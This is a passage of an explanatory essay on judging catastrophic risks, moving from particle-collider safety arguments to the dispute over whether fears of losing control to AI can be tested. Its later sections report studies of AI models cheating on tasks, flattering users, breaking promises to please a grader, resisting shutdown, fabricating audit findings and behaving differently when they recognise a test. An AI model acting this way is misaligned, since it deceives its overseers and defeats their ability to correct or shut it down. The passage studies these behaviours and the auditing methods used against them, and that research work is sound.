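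But even apart from selection effects, survival can be weak evidence. It has no bearing on neutral black holes that pass through the earth, or on dangers nature has never produced. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes from their limits on these grounds, and the mathematician Olle Häggström contrasts the collider with AI. Someone who relies on the white dwarfs also doesn't need to take a side in the dispute about selection effects.

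### When the safety argument may be wrong

A safety argument, like a calculated accident rate, may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues give a formula for this problem. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a sound argument then contributes just under one in a billion to the overall probability of disaster. The possibility of a flawed one contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the figure in the report.

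A more precise version of the same argument would hardly help. If the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. The total would also be about one in a million if the report called the disaster impossible, because that would make the first term zero and leave the second unchanged.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many errors don't lead to retraction, though physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

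Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists put the risk of dangerous strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. According to Ord and colleagues, it was flawed because it ignored the selection effect, and the collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed. If Thomas is right, the flaw was less serious than they thought, but the physicists had still not considered the selection effect.

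A second, independent argument helps much more than extra precision. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example, this reduces the second term from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion.

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. The argument about charge matters only if black holes don't evaporate, and the argument about white dwarfs matters only if black holes also lose their charge. The arguments about evaporation and charge rely on similar quantum physics and might fail together, so it would be wrong to multiply their chances of failure. The argument about white dwarfs relies mostly on well-tested physics and on observations of stars and cosmic rays, so it adds a good deal of support to the case.

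Ord and colleagues still thought that the collider's safety report did not settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They said nobody should assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

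Even if the reasoning about white dwarfs is mistaken, a disaster from collider black holes would require gravity to become strong at energies the collider can reach, the black holes to fail to evaporate, and the black holes to lose their charge anyway. If each of these had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all three would be 0.1%, and most physicists would consider 1 in 10 absurdly high for the failure of Hawking radiation. However, the physics behind these judgements might itself contain the undiscovered flaw.

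Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though no argument can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. The collider was different because people had described a mechanism that would operate only if somebody switched the machine on. For such cases, Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work.

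## Loss of control to AI: the dispute over testability

Physicists could use old stars to check whether black holes made in colliders would be dangerous, but there is no comparable check for artificial intelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would kill everyone, people can learn this in advance only by reasoning about such a machine and by studying weaker ones. Their critics think the reasoning has become detached from the evidence.

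### Before and after

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if machines don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He and Yudkowsky do not claim that the machines would hate people.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the way companies make AI to produce a machine that doesn't care about people. Developers train a modern AI with gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network so that it scores better on some measure. Nobody writes the AI's aims into it by hand. The two compare this training with natural selection, which produced a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. They think it is just as hard to predict what an AI will pursue once it has more power than it had in training.

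Their central argument is that testing an AI and correcting it cannot be enough. Developers can try out their methods and survive the mistakes only until an AI is strong enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. By then the methods must already work on an AI that sees a realistic chance of killing everyone, but people can safely test them only on AIs that see no such chance.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* considers some ways to narrow the gap. Researchers might learn to read an AI's internal states well enough to predict what it would do with a real chance to take over. But the prediction would depend on a theory of minds that nobody had tested on a superintelligence, and the AI's mind might change a great deal before it became superintelligent. Researchers might also trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a weapon, but an AI that is easy to fool may be a poor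 guide to one that builds a real weapon and understands it. These tests are all partial, and the complaint is that only the decisive test could check their bridge assumptions.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who call this unscientific talk to the designers of space probes. These engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, but they work from strong theories, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack.

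The supplement also imagines aliens who offer the earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star, but will destroy the earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have had a great deal of evidence for the theory and only a few small anomalies against it, such as the drift of Mercury's orbit. The delivery would still have failed, because Newton's theory breaks down near the speed of light.

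This example helps Yudkowsky and Soares less than they suppose. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is less than 1% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, about 19% too low at half of it, and more than two thirds too low at nine tenths. Couriers who could practise at gradually higher speeds would have seen the error grow and corrected for it. The example shows that a large untested jump is dangerous, but not that AI requires one. Yudkowsky and Soares can show that only by adding that an AI, unlike a package, may notice when nobody can stop it.

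### The critics' case

The complaint about testability is older than the book. In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay on the website of his firm, a16z, in which he complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia". Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, describes the essay as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was near. These are good questions, and people who want to build the AI also need an answer to the last one.

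Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a much more careful case in November 2025. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open their essay by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer, as does Soares, the president of an institute known for its warnings about AI.

Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about the results of existing training methods, so existing AIs, and not only a hostile superintelligence, ought to provide some evidence for it. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about earlier systems. The word "functionally" matters because such a theory could still fail a test in Popper's sense, but too late for the result to be useful.

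The supplement does present evidence from existing AIs. Six kinds of misbehaviour, including cheating on programming tasks and flattering users, are said to fit a theory of "alien drives" much better than the idea that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human faults, so they fit a theory of human drives even better. They add that millions of people use AIs every day in situations unlike any in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

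Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's friendliness is weak evidence of its aims, because companies trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about anybody. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

However, the cookies are fairly weak evidence. The plot is implausible because people have long experience of co-workers, hardly any of whom poison anyone. Nobody has experience of superintelligences, so the example mostly returns the argument to how likely the danger was to begin with.

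Barnett and colleagues also slightly weaken their own charge that the theory is untestable when they say it would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting. If so, the theory made a prediction about present systems that failed. A commenter signing as S.K., who answered the essay point by point, denies that the theory predicts this, arguing that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so one that tried would gain nothing.

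That is a reasonable reply, but the theory's defenders then have to find its predictions elsewhere. The list of misbehaviour could supply some, if those who treat it as evidence accept that well-behaved AIs would have counted seriously against the theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that such misbehaviour had a 90% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Seeing it favours the theory by a factor of 1.5, but not seeing it would have favoured the opposite view by a factor of 4 (0.4 to 0.1).

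Barnett and colleagues also criticize the comparison of AI training with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. They think gradient descent is more like a child's learning, and they argue that upbringing has predictable results. For example, people who grow up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

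S.K. objects that this is much less true of extramarital sex. Another reader, commenting on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, points out that developers don't choose the numbers in a network one by one. They choose a score and a simple rule for improving it, so their control is less precise than it sounds. A third reader thinks the argument about alien drives is unnecessary, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That view makes the fear easier to defend but harder to test, because neither human-like nor alien behaviour in today's AIs would then count against it.

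### Who predicted what

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or predict that AIs with such command of language would be so easy to make friendly. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two took the prospect of powerful AI seriously when most people dismissed it, and that AIs do cheat in the ways they feared.

The second of these successes is not very impressive. One forum reader traces the problem to a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004 another team rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it learned to drive forwards and then backwards along a straight stretch instead of going round. Specialists therefore already knew that programs could exploit a badly chosen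 reward, and Lakatos would have given a theory little credit for predicting further cases.

Some early predictions were also too hard to refute. A 2007 essay from Yudkowsky's institute implied that an AI without a body could make money, charm people and achieve a good deal over the internet. This prediction has held up well, but an AI that failed at these things would not have refuted it, since a later one might have succeeded.

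A common defence is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Similarly, nobody can predict a chess program's moves against an amateur, but it is easy to predict that the program will win.

Both examples are sound, but the confidence in each comes from earlier tests. Physicists have measured half-lives on enormous numbers of atoms, and chess programs have beaten a great many people. Most theories that predict a final outcome also predict something that can be observed before it. For example, astronomers who thought asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit the Earth could predict where it would next appear in the sky. It would be unfair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for the date of every advance in AI, but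 if they understand training well enough to be nearly certain of the result, they should be able to predict something distinctive about weaker systems.

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect the winnings, so an ordinary bet is a poor way to make people commit themselves. The forum readers discussed an alternative in which the sceptic pays first and the worrier repays more later if both are still alive. Suppose the sceptic pays $1,000 now. Ignoring investment returns, a worrier who puts the risk at 10% should agree to repay up to about $1,111, because there is a 90% chance of having to do so. But one sceptic guessed that there was a 25% chance that the other person would fail to pay, and he would need at least $1,333 to cover that risk. He and the worrier could not agree on a bet, even though they disagree a great deal about the danger. A worrier who is 95% sure of disaster should agree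 to repay up to $20,000, so the method works better for testing people who say they are nearly certain.

### Falsifiable compared with what?

Some people who fear losing control to AI argue that a theory can be unfalsifiable only in comparison with a rival. Suppose a fire starts in a house where a dog is asleep. Anna expects the fire to spread and kill the dog, Ben expects it to go out, and Carl expects it to spread without harming the dog. As the fire spreads, the evidence favors Anna's view over Ben's. It doesn't favor either Anna's view or Carl's over the other, so Carl can't dismiss hers as untested without dismissing his own.

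On this account, people who doubted that powerful AI would ever arrive are in Ben's position, and those who now expect it to arrive and be harmless are in Carl's. If those who fear powerful AI and those who expect it to be harmless predict the same events until the end, earlier evidence cannot favour either view. A sceptic who calls the fear unfalsifiable should say instead that it seemed improbable from the start.

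Others reply that one side of a dispute can be falsifiable when the other is not. If one person says that the sky is green and another says that it may or may not be, only the first can be wrong. The second claim is unfalsifiable in Popper's sense, regardless of what anyone else believes.

Both sides have a point, because Popper's criterion applies to one theory at a time, whereas a likelihood ratio compares two. The ratio also shows why a theory that allows every outcome is at a disadvantage. Suppose a sceptic had been 90% sure that AIs would be easy to make helpful, while the chance was 50% under the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares. If AIs did prove easy to make helpful, that would favour the sceptic's view by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5). The theory would not be refuted, but it would become less probable relative to the sceptic's view, because the sceptic's riskier prediction was correct.

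Barnett and colleagues fault Yudkowsky and Soares for not predicting friendly language models. This would be a strong argument if they could point to sceptics who had predicted them, but they do not name anyone who did.

### The burden of proof

In 2017 the mathematician Olle Häggström complained about "vulgopopperians", his name for sceptics who put the whole burden of proof on the other side. He said they know a little Popper, are fond of the white swan example, and find a similar asymmetry in every dispute, always in favour of the view they already prefer.

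Häggström had in mind two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. Their dispute was about whether human technology could produce a superintelligence by 2100, not whether it would kill anyone. By his account, Lappin and Dubhashi treated "no" as the default answer, which would stand until somebody built the machine, just as "all swans are white" stands until somebody finds a swan of another color. They dismissed all other evidence as showing a "mere logical possibility".

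Häggström pointed out that someone with the opposite preference could just as easily assume that superintelligence is within reach until sceptics identify a definite obstacle, such as a theorem showing that only a hopelessly long search could find a design. He thought both positions arbitrary and wanted to treat the two hypotheses alike. Progress since 2017 has made the sceptical hypothesis much harder to believe, although nobody has met his colleagues' standard by building a superintelligence.

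Dubhashi compared the fear of AI to the fear that the collider would make a black hole. Häggström answered that physicists had strong arguments that the collider was safe, while for AI there was only an intuition that the probability was small. Dubhashi then asked whether one has to calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before calling other problems more pressing.

There are far too many disaster scenarios to require a safety argument for each. But loss of control to AI, like the collider disaster, has a proposed mechanism that would operate only if somebody built the machine. AI has no safety argument similar to the collider's. That is not evidence that AI is dangerous, but it does mean that people who cite the collider as a false alarm are leaving out the work that showed it was false.

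### Why theory may not settle it

Perhaps theorists could supply the missing argument. Kovarik and colleagues set out what that would require. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme.

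The argument for the loss-of-control hypothesis has four steps. First, people cannot specify exactly what they value. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Third, people need those surroundings to live. Fourth, restraints fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot that has orders to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that has no such orders, or rub out the chalk.

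A model can help to evaluate this argument only if it represents what each step is about. This rules out many simple models:

| A useful model must | An example that fails |
|---|---|
| build ideas such as "harm" from simpler parts | a game with one button for helping and one for harming |
| let the AI change or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, an online meeting space full of inert objects |
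| include outcomes that represent human extinction | Coast Runners, a racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| give the AI some way past its restraints | a model of the earth inside the game Minecraft |
| be a genuine attempt to represent the real problem | chess, as a model of a medieval war |

To prove anything rigorously, theorists also need a model simple enough for experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. Experts can do this for some versions of poker, but every condition in the table makes it harder. Experiments may also require ever more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore worry that existing methods might miss a real danger.

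They qualify this heavily. Even someone who doubts the danger could accept the law, since it concerns only the extreme case and people may never build an AI that powerful. They discuss only AIs that pursue goals their designers did not intend, not deliberate misuse. Their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A model too complex for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, the law also has the weakness that no harmless AI could refute it. Its defenders could always say that the AI had not pursued its goal hard enough. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish the law from a quantitative version, which would specify how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster. A test could refute that version, but they do not attempt to provide it.

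Theorists may not need a full solution, though. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked out only that in a nuclear explosion the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, not everything else the explosion would do to the air. A similar result for AI might prove that a machine restricted to certain actions could do only a limited amount of damage. But the proof would have to cover ways around the restrictions that nobody had thought of, and engineers have the same trouble when they try to list every way a reactor can fail.

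### How sharp is the step?

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the time before an AI could conquer the world and the time after. Most technologies improve step by step, and people made cars and aeroplanes safer by using them, noticing problems and fixing them. There are many intermediate cases between a powerless agent and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. AIs will pass through this range too, they argue, which gives people time to correct them. They add that this kind of correction has worked so far, since language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

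*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and counts it among the three main objections in the media. Lawfare's review of the book also lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as a question that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, along with how hard it is to give an AI the right aims and whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat humanity.

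Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they will one day be strong enough to roast their masters. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An AI's behaviour may change suddenly even if its power grows gradually. If it behaves well only because it expects people to stop it otherwise, a very small increase in power could change what it does. The Microsoft example doesn't address this, because Microsoft consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help exterminate humanity however powerful the company became. The record of language models doesn't address it either, since it shows that developers can fix the faults they notice in systems that cannot resist.

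But gradual growth does help if AIs with bad aims sometimes act too early. Suppose developers build 50 increasingly powerful systems that all secretly want to take over, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging its strength and getting caught. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets caught is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. If none is caught, that favours the view that they are harmless by about 13 to 1, assuming that harmless systems never make such attempts. If the systems are so alike that they all make the same mistakes, either all get caught or none does, so the chance of a warning falls to 5% and the absence of one is much weaker evidence.

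A warning also helps only if developers remove the cause, not just the symptom. S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company fails to notice that one generation of AI has the wrong aims, and discovers the problem only after the next generation has turned against it. As a story, it is no better evidence than the dragons. But *AI 2027* does claim that people will find it much easier to notice bad aims if AIs at that stage still reason mostly in English and the text faithfully reflects their thinking. Researchers can check whether those conditions hold as the systems improve.

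Barnett and colleagues' optimism also has testable consequences. If they are right, developers should remain able to correct the faults they find, even in systems with some ability to resist. A serious fault that came back after every attempt to remove it would be evidence against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares could predict that AIs' good behaviour will break down as they get real opportunities to gain power, well before any AI could kill everyone. If they instead expect every such AI to behave well until it is sure to win, no observation of weaker systems' behaviour can confirm their fear in time, and they cannot fairly object if critics find the argument alone insufficient for near-certainty.

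## Loss of control to AI: what tests on present systems can show

For a superintelligence to kill everyone, several things would all have to go wrong, and researchers can test some of them on the AIs that already exist. The claim that this will happen has five links:

| Link | What people can test now | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful enough to overcome humanity | how fast abilities grow between generations of models | abilities level off for several generations despite more spending |
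| Training leaves it with aims its makers did not intend | what models do in settings unlike their training | models keep doing what their makers meant in many unfamiliar settings |
| Those aims lead it to seek power | whether models resist shutdown or gather resources | models ignore chances to gain power that would help them |
| People do not catch the fault in time | whether auditors find faults that somebody planted | auditors find nearly all of them, with few false alarms, as models improve |
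| The result is catastrophic | nothing directly | a good argument that people could always recover |

The claim fails if any one link fails, so tests on present systems could do more to refute it than to establish it, provided their results carry over to stronger systems.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AIs arrive, their goals might lead them to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any that would harm them. Disaster requires all four protections to fail, and the philosophers argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk of this must be unreasonably confident in the protections.

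How reliable the four protections must be depends on what level of risk counts as significant. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. Reducing the risk to 1% requires a 68% chance for each, which is hardly unreasonable confidence. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 requires a 90% chance for each.

The first link is the easiest to track, because companies constantly measure what their models can do. Those abilities have kept growing. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI might not have to be smarter than people, since millions of AIs of roughly human ability could be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. A long halt in progress would count against this link, but perhaps only while it lasted, because the question Cappelen and colleagues ask covers the next few thousand years.

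### Traits that nobody rewarded

Most of the relevant experiments concern the second link. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can earn a high score for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. It had learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, and the two behaviours looked the same until someone moved the coin.

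Such mistakes are common, and nobody can yet predict them well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They say the field still lacks a principled account of which goals an agent will carry into a new setting.

Training can even spread a trait that it doesn't directly reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a model's 100 answers flatter the user, and that 60% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If training keeps only the correct answers, it keeps 12 flattering ones and 32 others. Flattering answers then make up 27% of those kept, up from 20% of the original set, although the grading measured only correctness.

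*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation of this effect, along with tests on small language models. In the simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how strongly an added trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. This explains how training could produce an unintended trait, but not how often a dangerous trait correlates with success.

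### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were badly misaligned, such as the claim that AIs should enslave people. The original model gave no badly misaligned answers to those questions.

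The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. In a second set of examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples answered the other questions normally.

Nobody can easily claim this result as a success for their theory. Experts surveyed before publication did not expect it, and Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he would not have predicted it either. He thought it might be good news, because it suggested that a model's good traits are tied together. If the model had written bad code but otherwise remained pleasant, probably nobody would have counted that as evidence against the danger. The experiment shows that a narrow change in training can have broad effects that its designers did not foresee, but it is only weak evidence for the claim as a whole.

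Betley's team also gave the model bad examples on purpose, so a bridge assumption is that ordinary training can have a similar effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later made this more plausible by finding that models that had learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. Developers can reduce the effect by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so that cheating does not teach it to disobey them. But Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until a cue triggers it.

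### Whose preferences a model follows

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deception, set out to measure one unintended aim in models, pleasing the grader. This aim is hard to distinguish from the aim of doing what the developers intend, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The team therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two aims in conflict.

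Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy uses the grader's preferred style in its documents, the model is following the grader. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders wanted, never how AIs behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate what they had read. The researchers repeated the test with two other harmless choices of style, and with users or European law in place of the leaders.

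They used the method on four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. They hypothesized that reinforcement learning is the main cause of grader-following, which should therefore grow over the run. Grader-following did grow on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents instead put users, leaders and the law in conflict, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

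A further experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of trials in which it did so:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

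The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late stage. A late model's honesty therefore depends on what it believes about its grader. The 9% is lower than either early figure, so an optimist could argue that a late model is very honest if it thinks honesty is rewarded, but it is unclear what such a model would do if it thought nobody was grading it.

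This was a better test of its hypothesis than the experiment with insecure code, because the researchers said what they expected and a flat trend would have counted against them. But a flat trend would have been weaker evidence than it should have been, because they revised their documents and training methods extensively before the measurements became reliable. They admit that if the method found nothing in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model didn't care about its grader or the method had failed.

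They had partly guarded against this by testing the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks. On one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original. The shifts were smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

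The o3 result applies to stronger systems only if it holds for other training runs and for long projects as well as short programming tasks. It must also hold after the safety training that companies give the models they sell.

### A failed replication

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment as a course project, using Olmo 3, whose makers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

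This result favours the sceptics. Someone who still expects reinforcement learning to produce grader-following could reply that the documents failed to change what Olmo believed. That reply is ad hoc unless somebody checks it, for example by training a copy of Olmo to follow its grader and seeing whether the method detects this. If it does, the reply fails. They could also reply that Olmo had too little reinforcement learning, in which case the effect should appear after more of it. Others can run these checks because vigji published the code, the documents and all the results.

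One course project doesn't refute the o3 result, and both findings may be correct. If so, reinforcement learning produces grader-following in some models but not in others. That would count against the claim that training inevitably produces unintended aims, and it would give developers a reason to find out what Olmo's makers did differently.

### A forecast about varied training

If researchers understand why training produces grader-following, they should be able to predict when it will appear. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes grader-following more likely. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. With only one kind of task, a trick that works on that task can be reinforced by all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only ten updates, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in every task. In the toy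 model, enough variety makes this habit become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

Months later, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework leads to a similar forecast that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

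A laboratory could test this forecast by training copies of one model on one, ten or a hundred kinds of task, with equal computing power, and measuring how closely each copy follows its grader. If the copies trained on more kinds of task did not follow the grader more closely, the forecast would be wrong, at least for that model. The forecasters could hardly dismiss that result, because they offer their measurements as a way to settle such arguments.

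The forecast might fail because doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy for scoring well wherever the grader is good. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* concedes that it is "far from certain" that AIs will acquire such motives, since some training techniques can help well-behaved motives score almost as highly. Even if the forecast succeeds, it supports only the second link. A model that wants a high score from its grader doesn't necessarily want power over people, although it might if taking control of the grader became the surest way to score well.

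### Shutdown and audits

There is less evidence about the third link. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues report that, to finish a simple task, some models interfered with a mechanism for switching them off. One would expect this if most aims give an AI a reason to keep running. But a model might also do this because it was confused about which instruction took priority.

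Clearer instructions help to distinguish these explanations, because a confused model should stop interfering once it is told plainly not to. The wording made a large difference, but some models still interfered after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This is a real fault, though persisting with a small task is very different from planning to gain power. If every model had allowed the shutdown, that would probably have persuaded few people worried about loss of control that a superintelligence would do the same.

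Researchers can test the fourth link by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, to question other models that had secret instructions to misbehave. After training, it scored 72.7 on a measure of audit quality, slightly above the larger Opus 4.6 at 68.0. It also scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms, which matters because an auditor could catch every fault by reporting one in every model.

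This is encouraging for people who expect safety methods to improve along with AI. However, in earlier attempts, when the researchers rewarded the auditor for each investigation separately, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with nothing to hide. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu could point out that people noticed the fault and corrected it. Their opponents could reply that training had again produced something nobody wanted.

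The bridge assumption, that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, may be too optimistic. Rosu and Wang cite the study *AuditBench*, which found that current auditing systems largely failed against models that researchers had deliberately made hard to audit.

### From present models to stronger ones

All of these language models may be poor guides to the AI that people fear. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He expects the danger to come from AI that uses an algorithm of this kind. If he is right, experiments on o3 or Olmo are weak evidence about how a dangerous AI would acquire its aims, whether the results are alarming or reassuring. Researchers would have to start again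 with weak versions of the new kind of AI.

Stronger systems could also differ in kind without using a new algorithm. A model that plans poorly may show an unintended aim because it cannot hide it, while a better planner with the same aim may wait to act on it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If a badly behaved model can tell when people are testing it, it may do as well as a good one, so passing the test is little evidence that it behaves well otherwise. Bad results can mislead too, since a model might misbehave because it takes an artificial scene for a game.

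Højmark and colleagues met this problem when they told models what the grader and the users wanted. One model chose the users' preference because it thought the people running the test would reward that choice. The researchers used training to change models' beliefs partly to avoid such reasoning, but they are not sure this will work on future models, which might notice a planted belief.

Researchers can address both difficulties by measuring how behaviour changes from one model to the next. They can use the first few models in a series to predict how the next one will behave, then check the prediction. If the predictions keep succeeding as models grow stronger, the inference from present systems to future ones has passed a series of tests. If they suddenly fail, researchers learn that the new model is a different kind of system, ideally while it is still too weak to do much harm.

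*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from within training. It found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that a behaviour's frequency can change dramatically in between. It predicted the change with an equation from population genetics, using how common the behaviour is at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives.

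Invented figures can illustrate how an equation of this type works. Suppose a misbehaviour appears in 1% of answers, and its advantage adds 0.01 to the logarithm of its odds with each batch of training. It will reach 50% after about 460 batches and 99% after about 920. With an equal disadvantage, it will fall to 0.01% after 460 batches. A tester who assumes the rate will stay at 1% is badly wrong in both cases, but one who also measures the advantage can tell which way the rate will go.

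The researchers set the equation's one adjustable constant from a single run, then used the equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. The equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, using only measurements taken before training. These predictions could easily have been wrong, but they cover only the training of one family of models. Extrapolating from today's models to a superintelligence is a much larger step.

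A trend can also mislead when models recognise tests. If misbehaviour in tests falls from 8% to 4% to 2% over three generations, the models may be behaving better, or they may be getting better at recognising tests. If their behaviour is improving, misbehaviour in ordinary use should fall at about the same rate, and companies can check whether it does. This check works for faults that show up in ordinary use, such as cheating on programming tasks, but it cannot show what a model would do with an opportunity that never comes up there.

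### Links that no present test reaches

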